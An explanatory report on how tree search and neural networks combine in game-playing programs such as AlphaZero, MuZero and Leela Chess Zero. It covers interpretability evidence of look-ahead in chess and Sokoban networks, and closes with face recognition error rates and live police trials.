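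MuZero (2019) removed the rules from the search. AlphaZero had used them there to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of a game. MuZero uses three learned functions instead:

- *s*<sup>0</sup> = *h*(*o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>*t*</sub>) turns what the program has observed so far, such as recent board positions or video frames, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
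- *r*<sup>*k*</sup>, *s*<sup>*k*</sup> = *g*(*s*<sup>*k*−1</sup>, *a*<sup>*k*</sup>) takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- **p**<sup>*k*</sup>, *v*<sup>*k*</sup> = *f*(*s*<sup>*k*</sup>) gives a policy and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

The search runs almost as before, except that its tree consists of hidden states. A hidden state does not have to look like a board or contain enough information to reconstruct one. Training adjusts the three functions together so that the predicted rewards, policies and values over five simulated steps match what happened and what the search recommended. The model therefore has to represent only what matters for choosing an action.

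Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. MuZero also beat the previous best program, which did not plan, on 42 of 57 Atari video games. AlphaZero's method could not be used on these games without a simulator. MuZero still relied partly on the rules, because it learned by playing the real games, which supplied the scores and the legal moves in the current position, but it had to learn for itself what happens further ahead.

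### Alpha-beta search in Stockfish

Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero played, searched in a different way. It scored positions with a hand-written formula that added up weighted features such as material, pawn structure and the safety of the king, and it combined the scores by minimax. Alpha-beta pruning saved it from examining every branch. Suppose the program has established that move X is worth at least +0.2, and it finds that one reply to move Y leaves it at −0.5. It can drop Y without looking at the other replies, because the opponent could always choose that one. This shortcut never changes the answer, although Stockfish also used riskier ones based on rules of thumb. Its formula was so quick to compute that it examined about 70 million positions a second, almost 900 times as many as AlphaZero. (Later versions of Stockfish score positions with a small neural network but still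 use alpha-beta search.)

A wrong estimate also affects averaging and minimax differently. If 99 positions below a move have a value of 0.1 and the network mistakenly gives another one 0.9, the average rises only to 0.108. Minimax can carry the 0.9 to the root, since it selects the highest or lowest value at each step. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is why averaging suits a neural network, whose errors tend to cancel out over a large tree. But if a single reply refutes a move, that reply barely lowers the average at first, and the search has to return to it many times before the move's score reflects the refutation.

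### What the method needs

Tree search needs time, a clear score and a model of what actions do. A learned model, unlike the rules of a game, can be wrong, and its errors may build up as the search goes deeper. Longer searches helped MuZero much less in Atari games than in Go, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed to a less accurate model. Their model also predicts a single outcome for each action, so it doesn't account for chance, and they did not address games with hidden information, such as poker.

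The score has to be precise enough for a program to calculate. Human Go players often stop before settling every boundary, then agree on which stones are dead, so the usual scoring methods are not well defined for unfinished positions. AlphaGo Zero trained with the stricter Tromp-Taylor rules, which give every final position a definite result. Outside games, somebody has to decide what the score should count. For example, a program that plans a car's route past a cyclist needs a number for how much delay a wider gap is worth.

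AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds to run 1,600 simulations for each move, which is fast enough for a board game but would be slow in traffic. Training takes far more computation. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games and trained for nine hours on chess and 13 days on Go. The chess training in Silver and colleagues' preprint involved 44 million games. That much trial and error is practical only where losing a game has no consequence beyond the computing time used.

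## How much does search add to a network's first answer?

The most direct way to measure what search adds is to compare a network's play with search to its play when it immediately chooses its most probable move. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero in 2017. They trained a larger version of the program for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, then entered it in a tournament of Go programs with five seconds per move. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

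Elo ratings turn a difference in points into an expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. A player who is *D* points ahead should score

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

per game, which is about 76 percent for a lead of 200 points and 91 percent for 400. Taken literally, AlphaGo Zero's lead of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. No tournament can measure odds that long directly, so the exact size of the gap should not be taken too seriously.

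The network alone was still a strong player. It was rated only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui, even though that version used search and ran on 176 graphics processors.

### The same comparison in chess

Ruoss and colleagues ran a similar test on AlphaZero and on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method. Each program played in three ways, in a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. Each also attempted 10,000 chess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program found every move of the solution.

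| Program | How it chose a move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value of the position after each legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Tree search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Value of the position after each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Tree search, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

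Searching with 400 simulations added 693 Elo points to the policy alone for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela. By the Elo formula, the searching version should score about 98 percent against its own policy for AlphaZero and 96 percent for Leela. This was a small search for AlphaZero, which examined 400 positions in a two-hundredth of a second in its match against Stockfish.

The choice of network mattered nearly as much as search. Without search, Leela's policy was 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's and 178 points weaker than AlphaZero with search.

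### What "without search" means

Ruoss and colleagues count the middle method in the table as playing without search, although it computes the position after each legal move. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) say in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that this emulates a depth-one search and uses roughly 20 network evaluations per move.

Looking one move ahead accounts for 215 of AlphaZero's 693 points and 126 of Leela's 566. The split is approximate because the first method uses the network's policy and the second uses its value, and one may be better trained than the other.

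Ruoss and colleagues' own network does not search even one move ahead, because it scores each legal move without computing the resulting position. Other researchers use "searchless" more loosely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) describes work on "searchless" chess that includes single forward passes, one-move lookups and even shallow beam procedures that stand in for a tree search.

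A method without tree search can also take as long as one with it. Leela took 4.3 milliseconds to choose a move from its policy and 116 milliseconds to run a search of 400 simulations. Scoring the position after each legal move took 117 milliseconds, because the program ran the network on those positions one at a time.

### Diminishing returns

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, tested a small chess network with five amounts of search to measure how the benefit changes as the search gets longer. The network had 6.32 million parameters and learned from self-play in two and a half days on a computer rented for $43.20.

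| Visits per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 visits produced half of the total gain of 1,593 points. The last 90,000 produced less than a tenth of it.

To get these ratings, Braun played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, restricted to a fixed number of positions per move. A published calibration supplied a rating *R* for each restricted version. If the network scored a fraction *s* of the points, its own rating was

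*R* + 400 log<sub>10</sub>(*s* / (1 − *s*)),

which is the Elo formula solved for the rating. With 100,000 visits, the network scored 53 percent against an opponent rated 3,230, which gives 3,251.

The ratings have margins of error of about 50 points, not counting any error in the calibration. Braun tested each search budget against two opponents, and at 100 visits the two sets of results implied ratings 128 points apart. The returns clearly diminish, but the matches are too imprecise to show that the last step gained less than the one before it. The longest searches also followed 16 lines of play at once to save time, so each line started before the results of the others were in. This may have lowered their ratings by a few points.

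The returns diminish partly because a longer search often picks the same move as a shorter one. In another of Braun's tests, a search with 600 visits chose the same move as one with 10,000 visits in 72.4 percent of positions. The longer search could improve the program's play only in the remaining 27.6 percent, and some of those positions probably had two moves that were about equally good.

### The exchange rate between training and search

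Developers can make a game-playing program stronger by training its network for longer or by letting it search more before each move. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how well one substitutes for the other in Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex suits the study because its rules are simple and the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training, and had snapshots play using search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

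On a 9 by 9 board, ten times as much computation in training replaced about 15 times as much computation at test time, with no change in strength. For a given strength, the two amounts are therefore related by approximately

test-time compute ∝ (training compute)<sup>−1.18</sup>,

since 10<sup>1.18</sup> is about 15. For example, if a program needs to examine 450 positions per move, a network with ten times the training would need about 30, and one with a hundred times the training would need two. The exchange ends there, because a program can't examine less than one position.

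Training usually takes much more compute than search, so replacing search with more training doesn't always reduce the total. Suppose training takes *C* units of compute and the program later uses a total of *S* units on search. Ten times the training would change the overall compute from *C* + *S* to 10*C* + *S*/15, which is lower only if *S* is more than about 9.6 times *C*. Further training may therefore be worthwhile for a program that will play millions of games, but one that will play only a few matches should search instead.

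Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less computation at test time than in training, and was surprised that one kind of computation could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's answers for every position that might come up.

The exchange rate between training and search comes from one small game, in which the best networks reached perfect play and more search could not improve it. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites only Jones for the exchange between training and search. Braun provides a rough comparison for chess. A network trained on the games of another with 13.4 times as many parameters reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 visits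 per move. The larger network was about as strong with 1,000 visits per move.

### How strong a network can be on its own

The best case for doing without search comes from networks that learned from a search program. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached an Elo rating of 2299 in their tournament. That was 522 points above AlphaZero's policy, 307 above AlphaZero looking one move ahead, and 171 below AlphaZero with 400 simulations. The network solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles, almost exactly as many as AlphaZero with search.

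*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, May 2026) reported a stronger network whose design reflects how chess pieces move. In a tournament with ratings scaled to keep the network of Ruoss and colleagues at its earlier 2299, the new network reached 2374 with a single forward pass and 2466 when it evaluated the position after each legal move. The single pass took about 1/56 of the computation the older network needed to score all its moves. Each rating has a margin of error of nearly 40 points, so the 75-point lead from a single pass is likely but not certain, while the 167-point lead from evaluating each move is clear.

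Both networks learned from the results of search. Ruoss and colleagues trained theirs on Stockfish's scores, and Monroe and colleagues used games in which Leela had searched 600 positions before each move. That leaves open whether such a network has also learned to look ahead within a forward pass.

Leela had already won three online events ahead of Stockfish with networks of the Chessformer type, but it used search, so those results are better evidence of how a stronger first answer helps a search. In matches of 2,000 games with search, replacing Leela's older network with the new one added between 105 and 112 points, and the gain hardly changed when both sides had four times as much time. Without search, the new network's policy was 278 points stronger than the old one's. The two tests used different conditions, but they suggest that search makes up for some, but not all, of a network's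 weaknesses.

Imitating a search may not be the best preparation for playing without one. Miłosz and colleagues point out that Chessformer learned to predict how a search had divided its visits among moves, which is only a rough guide to the best move when playing without search. It also learned from the games of a stronger player, which reach different positions from its own. They trained the network further by having it play itself without search. Its score on a large set of puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, and its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly. A version trained on puzzles alone improved most at puzzles but lost roughly 260 Elo points. Puzzle scores are therefore weak evidence that a network plays as well as a program that searches.

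### Why one network had ratings of 2895 and 2299

On the chess website Lichess, the network built by Ruoss and colleagues reached a rating of 2895 when it played only people and 2299 when it played mostly other programs. The researchers offer three possible explanations for the difference but don't decide between them.

Lichess ratings earned against people and against programs are on different scales. An Elo rating has meaning only relative to the other players in the same pool. As Jones explains, adding the same number to everybody's rating would not change any predictions. Most people on Lichess rarely play against programs, which leaves few games for comparing the two groups' ratings.

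Ratings can disagree even when researchers fix the scale in the same way. Ruoss and colleagues rate AlphaZero's policy at 1777, while Monroe and Chalmers rate it at 1620, although both set the 270-million-parameter network at 2299. For the same reason, we can't tell which program is stronger by comparing Braun's 3251 with Leela's 2858. Elo ratings also rest on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. A rating can therefore hide a weakness that a particular opponent can exploit, as happened with superhuman Go programs.

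Another explanation is that programs punish mistakes that people miss. Strong human players who reviewed the network's games for Ruoss and colleagues described its style as aggressive, with frequent sacrifices that were hard to answer but not always sound. In most of its losses to programs, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game, it captured a pawn with its bishop and lost the bishop when the opponent advanced another pawn. Even a short search can catch an error like this, because the refutation comes on the next move.

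The third explanation is that people tend to resign when they are losing badly, while programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing games. Its training labels gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100 percent, however many moves it took. Several moves in a won position could therefore get the top score, and the network had no record of its earlier moves to help it stick to one plan. In one game, it chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. It could keep switching plans until it drew or even lost.

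The network also couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. Its input described only the current board. More training would not have fixed this, and neither would a search that started without the game's history.

Ruoss and colleagues added a workaround for each fault. If a move would complete a repetition, the program set its winning chance to 50 percent, though it still couldn't detect a forced repetition in advance. If the network gave its top five moves more than a 99 percent chance of winning and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The rating of 2895 thus includes some help from a search program in games that were already nearly won.

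Miłosz and colleagues think "grandmaster" is too strong a word for networks like this one. Almost all the evidence from play against people comes from fast online games, and online ratings are much higher than ratings from games played in person. None of the networks has played the slow games that would settle the question.

### Unfamiliar positions

A search applies the rules in every position, while a network alone depends on what it learned from its training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how far that learning extends. They took the data from Ruoss and colleagues and removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as a third queen, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network on the remaining positions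 to predict Stockfish's best move. They also let the network choose illegal moves so they could count them.

The network's moves were all legal on familiar kinds of positions, more than 97 percent legal on the kinds that had been removed, and 90 percent legal on invented boards with up to 15 white knights. The quality of its moves fell more sharply. It chose Stockfish's first choice in 56 percent of ordinary test positions, about 30 percent of positions of the removed kinds and 2 percent of the boards full of knights. It did much better on puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, where it scored 68 percent, compared with 71 percent on ordinary puzzles, perhaps because a puzzle usually has only one good move.

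Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of the six players in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. Ruoss and colleagues had seen a similar drop with their smallest network, whose rating against programs fell from 2054 in ordinary chess to 1539 in Chess960.

On Lichess, however, Mészáros and colleagues' network had about the same rating in both games, 1550 and 1571. They suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so the shuffled pieces hurt both sides. Stockfish, by contrast, searches the same way wherever the pieces start. The experiment didn't include the same network with search added, so it can't show how much of the lost performance search would recover.

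The network came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. Ordinary Stockfish could not play because it searches for checkmate and White has no king. The researchers replaced it with Fairy-Stockfish, a version whose programmers had built in the variant's rules.

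## Does a network without a search procedure look ahead on its own?

A chess network can learn to look ahead to some extent within a forward pass. In difficult positions, Leela Chess Zero's network represents later moves in a combination and uses them to choose its first move.

Leela's network gives each of the 64 squares its own list of numbers, called activations, so researchers can look for traces of a future move in the lists for the squares it involves. The version that most researchers have studied updates these lists in 15 successive layers. Components called attention heads copy information between squares.

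### Three ways to look inside a network

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as a future move, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations probably contain that information. But the probe might have learned to compute the answer itself, so researchers also train one on a network with random parameters and compare the two. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information.

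Activation patching can test whether a network looks ahead. Researchers run the network on a chess position and on a slightly altered version, perhaps with one pawn missing. Then they run it on the original again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the network now assigns the correct move a much lower probability, its output depended on information stored there. A related method, ablation, sets activations to zero instead of replacing them.

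The third tool, the logit lens, shows roughly what move the network would have played if it had stopped at a given layer. The network's output stage normally turns the last layer's activations into move probabilities, but researchers can give it an earlier layer's activations instead.

### Later moves in Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) narrowed 900,000 chess puzzles to about 22,500 that Leela's network solved without search and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting both players' moves.

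If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, the square h4 should matter before any piece has gone there. Jenner and colleagues patched the square where the third move lands, and in layer 10 this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. (The log odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so this drop would take a move from 50 to 13 percent.) They also patched 61 other squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square. The most influential of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would take a move from 50 to 37 percent.

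An attention head labelled L12H12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. When the researchers set only the weight between these two squares to zero, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 to 18 percent. Setting all the other 4,095 weights to zero at once had a much smaller effect.

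Another 78 heads follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the move's destination. Among puzzles with more than three moves, blocking the heads for the piece that moved lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece would do after it arrived. A probe also identified the third move's destination with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on a random network.

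These results come from hard puzzles that the network solved, and may not hold for ordinary positions. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the others. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

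*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe was less accurate for later moves, and the seventh move appeared to be near the network's limit. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable. This suggests that the network represents both lines and that their later moves affect its choice between them.

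*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies BT4, a newer Leela network. The researchers trained simpler components to imitate the network's layers, which let them break its computation into features such as "an enemy rook defends this square". They then traced which features affected each candidate move. The 100 most influential features for each of the two leading moves overlapped by about 7 percent on average, and by 1.6 percent when the network rated one move clearly higher. The network thus evaluates candidate moves largely separately and in parallel. This resembles the branches of a search tree, but it may also reflect the output stage, which scores each move from its starting and destination squares.

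In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent and gave a pawn capture a higher one, 35.8 percent. When Lin and colleagues switched off a feature that detects White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6 percent. They concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence.

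### Planning in a box-pushing puzzle

The evidence for planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a search procedure or a separate model of the game. The network runs its three layers three times before each action and carries its activations over to the next action, so it can continue a computation across steps. Bush and colleagues say a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

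The probes predicted, for every square, which way the player would next push a box off it. Drawn on the board, the predictions formed routes between boxes and targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one.

To test whether the network acts on these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. When the researchers used the probes to write the long route into the last layer's activations, the player walked the long way in 98.8 percent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent. With random changes of the same size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

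The network's plans also predicted its later moves more accurately when Bush and colleagues gave it extra time by making the player stand still for the first five steps. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network had learned to gain this time by pacing in circles at the start of a level. Its plans predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance.

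Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the planning to particular parameters. Some of the network's activations form maps of the board, each representing a direction. A high value in a "right" map means that a box on that square will go right. The parameters that connect the maps extend a route by a square or so at a time. A wall produces negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last steps, and another route can then replace it. If two routes for the same box conflict, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

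Erasing what the network's 59 planning maps stored from one step to the next reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while erasing the 37 other sets of activations reduced it by 10.5 percent. When the parameters that extend routes were multiplied by 1.4, a network trained on 10 by 10 boards could solve a 40 by 40 level.

This network nearly meets the definition of a search system used here, because it generates routes, represents part of what each push would do, and selects among the results. But it is a special case because its activations are laid out like the board, which makes route-finding easy to learn. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

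### Do these methods overstate the case?

Probes can pick up information that merely accompanies a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier Sokoban probes had partly relied on such information. Their attempts to change the next action worked 20.7 percent of the time with a probe for the player's own movement, compared with 53.2 percent with the maps. The results for box movements were closer, at 82.5 percent with the probe and 86.3 percent with the maps.

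Patching shows that a square matters, but not why. Leela's network might have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces around h4 favours a sacrifice on g6, without representing any sequence of moves. Cruz admits that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Patching the squares of the opponent's replies also had little effect, which is odd because a good plan depends on those replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles are usually obvious.

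They answer such doubts mainly by noting that three different methods identify the same squares. Cruz adds that L12H12 responds to the same pattern of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or three to five, which would be surprising if the network had only memorised combinations. Taufeeque and colleagues have a better answer for Sokoban, because they describe a mechanism in the network's parameters, which are the same for every input. Nobody has described Leela's look-ahead in that much detail. It is reasonable to say that Leela's network looks ahead in some positions, but calling this search goes beyond the evidence.

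### Correct answers that the network discards

Looking ahead does not guarantee that the network plays the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read the provisional answer after each layer of the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They then ran a tournament in which each layer's answers were used to choose moves. The first layer had an Elo rating of 609, the middle layers about 1,000, the second-to-last layer 1,670 and the full network 2,268.

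The last layer greatly improves the network's play on average, but it also discards some correct solutions. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, Sandmann and colleagues collected 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and another 8,648 in which an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final answer was wrong. They included puzzles in the second group only if the network could find the rest of the solution after the first move was played for it.

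With so many layers, some could have found the right move by chance. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the discarded solutions and found the same pattern. The third move's square was unusually important, L12H12 carried information from it, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. Patching and ablation had somewhat smaller effects, partly because the correct move's probability was lower to begin with and had less room to fall.

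In 97.0 percent of these puzzles, the network's value output also rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose.

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the 8,648 puzzles. In 68.3 percent, the network played a quiet move instead. To find out whether its later layers favour safety, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed measures such as king safety from the hand-written formula of Stockfish 8. For each layer ℓ and measure *c*, they calculated

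Δ*c*<sub>ℓ</sub> = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) Δ*c*<sub>*m*</sub>,

where π<sub>ℓ</sub>(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*, and Δ*c*<sub>*m*</sub> is how much the move changes the measure. Suppose a layer gives 0.7 to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 0.3 to one that worsens it by 20. Its preference for king safety is then 7 − 6 = 1 point. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while late layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

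The researchers then steered the network, changing the activations in its second-to-last layer to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. They had chosen the direction of the change using positions from ordinary games and its strength using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. Steering recovered 71.7 percent of the discarded solutions. On the 10,000 puzzles, it raised the solve rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved.

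Steering in random directions had much less effect, so the preference for safety is probably a major cause of the errors. But steering also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved without it, so some of its benefit may come from making the network more aggressive, which suits puzzles full of sacrifices, rather than from restoring an answer the network had already found.

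Leela's policy learns to imitate a search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the 8,648 puzzles. On average, it put 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move, so the training target does not explain the policy's mistakes. The positions probably never came up in training, where preferring safe moves usually works.

They also ran the full chess program with different limits on its search, using the policy from either the last layer or the one before it. The table shows how often it played the correct first move in the 8,648 puzzles.

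| Positions searched | Policy from the last layer | Policy from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Search corrected nearly all of the errors, but it had to examine more positions because the last layer preferred safe moves. With the second-to-last layer's policy, the solve rate was already 86.4 percent after 32 positions, more than half the rate that the last layer's policy needed 128 positions to reach. The last layer helped in the puzzles that the network had solved. The second-to-last layer's policy found the right move in only 76.7 percent of those without search, though searching eight positions raised this to 98.6 percent.

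Sandmann and colleagues found discarded solutions in other Leela networks too, but they tested the causes in only one.

### What an explicit search can still do

Internal look-ahead makes recognition harder to distinguish from search, since a single forward pass can include some reasoning about consequences. But Leela's network can't add layers when a combination runs past the seventh move, whereas a search program can keep examining positions until its time runs out. The Sokoban network is in between, because it can keep planning while the player stands still or paces.

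Habits from training sometimes override look-ahead inside Leela's network. These habits also influence a tree search through the policy, but their influence shrinks as the number of visits grows. Errors in the network's values can also mislead a search. In 49 of the 8,648 puzzles, the training search failed to favour the solution, mostly because the network's value output rated the position after the winning move as lost.

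An explicit search is also easier to inspect, because its tree records which positions the program examined and which reply counted against a move. Lin and colleagues had to train their replacement components on data from 800 million board squares to get a comparable account of BT4, and they still could not interpret some of the features. Although the search tree records the value of each position, it does not show how the network arrived at that value.

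## When do recognition systems fail without anyone trying to fool them?

Face recognition programs fail mainly on poor photographs, on faces that have aged a lot, and on different people whose embeddings are close together. The best programs rarely fail on good photographs. In 2023, a program from Idemia correctly matched 99.88 percent of faces in NIST's mugshot test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its newest program came first on mugshots, even with a gallery of 12 million people. It also made over 40 percent fewer errors on visa and border photographs than the company's 2025 entry, though the announcement gives no error rates.

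Some programs on the market are less accurate. One from Iris ID ranked 112th on border photographs in a test with more than 350 entries. It missed 1.08 percent of genuine pairs at a false match rate of one in a million (Biometric Update, *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*).

### Poor photographs and ageing faces

Grother illustrated the remaining problems with photographs of himself. He added a 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people, then had ten programs search for it using other photographs of him. They ranked the portrait first, with a high score, even when the search photograph was in shadow or showed him in profile. They did worse with three other photographs. For one, they ranked the portrait first but with a weak score. For another, only one program found it, in 15th place. For the third, it did not appear among the top 50 candidates.

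A poor photograph can also cause a false match. Grother shows a face of only 32 by 24 pixels that gets a high similarity score against a picture of somebody else. Both kinds of error become more common as a face turns away from the camera.

Age matters most for people whose first photograph dates from childhood. In a NIST test with a gallery of 1.6 million air travellers, a 2024 program from Clearview AI used photographs taken ten years later to search for people first photographed in their early teens. It missed 15.5 percent of the women and 22.3 percent of the men. The program was most accurate for people first photographed between the ages of 30 and 60. Some other programs did much better with teenagers.

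### Who gets the false matches

A face recognition program's overall false match rate can hide large differences between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives the rates for one program at a single threshold. The program falsely matched two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about one comparison in 16,000, and two different Nigerian women over 65 in about one in 72.

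The differences carry over to searches of a gallery. With another program, NIST set the threshold so that 0.2 percent of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery produced a false match. The rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or around 40 percent. Part of this gap comes from the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. Each search for an East Asian woman therefore had 3.4 times as many chances to produce a false match within her own group, and the gap per comparison is closer to a factor of 60. With a third program, no group had more than three times the rate of Eastern European women.

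A group can be a minority in the gallery and still get most of the false matches. NIST gives the example of a gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men and a program that falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in ten million. If the program never matches a woman to a man, a search for a woman who is not in the gallery has about an 18 percent chance of producing a false match, compared with 0.8 percent for a man.

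NIST's 2019 report on demographics in face recognition found that false positive rates, which count matches between strangers, often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. False negative rates, which count failures to match two photographs of the same person, often differed by less than a factor of three. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes the two errors to different causes. False negatives depend heavily on photography. A camera may underexpose dark skin, for example, or catch a very tall person's face at an angle. False positive rates differ even when the photographs are perfect, because the program gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from some groups than from others. This may be because its training data contained too few people from those groups.

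Better cameras would therefore do little to narrow the larger of the two gaps. Because a system usually can't adjust its threshold for each person, NIST advises owners to set the threshold for the group with the most false matches. This causes more misses for everybody else.

### A live trial in Western Australia

Between June and October 2026, police in Western Australia placed cameras on or near a marked van in 43 locations and compared passers-by with a list of people they were looking for. According to the final figures in the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the system scanned 1,380,882 faces and produced 292 alerts, nine of which were wrong. Police arrested 122 people during the trial.

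The police give the error rate as 0.00065 percent, which is the nine wrong alerts divided by all the faces scanned. Those nine were 3.1 percent of all alerts. A passer-by can use the lower figure to judge how likely a scan is to cause a wrong alert, but an officer who has just received an alert needs the higher one. Because there were only nine errors, the long-run share of wrong alerts could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6 percent.

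The share of alerts that are wrong depends on the crowd as well as the software, and it rises when fewer people in the crowd are wanted. At the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, about a third of the usual number per face. If wrong alerts were as common per face there as in the whole trial, one or two of the 15 would have been wrong, or around 10 percent.

The short list of wanted people helped keep errors down. It held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. If the system compared every face with all of them, it made about 5.5 billion comparisons, with one false match for every 600 million. This is much stricter than the rate of one in a million NIST often uses in its tests. Such a strict threshold probably let some wanted people walk past, but the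 trial's totals don't include misses, which the police could count only if they knew who had been in the crowd.

A smaller British trial had no false alerts. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition for immigration* reports that immigration officers used a list of up to 4,868 people at the port of Holyhead in November 2025. The cameras scanned about 7,500 faces. This suggests that the system met its target of at most one false alert per 1,000 faces, but a system that averaged one per 2,500 would still have about a 5 percent chance of no false alerts in a trial of that size.

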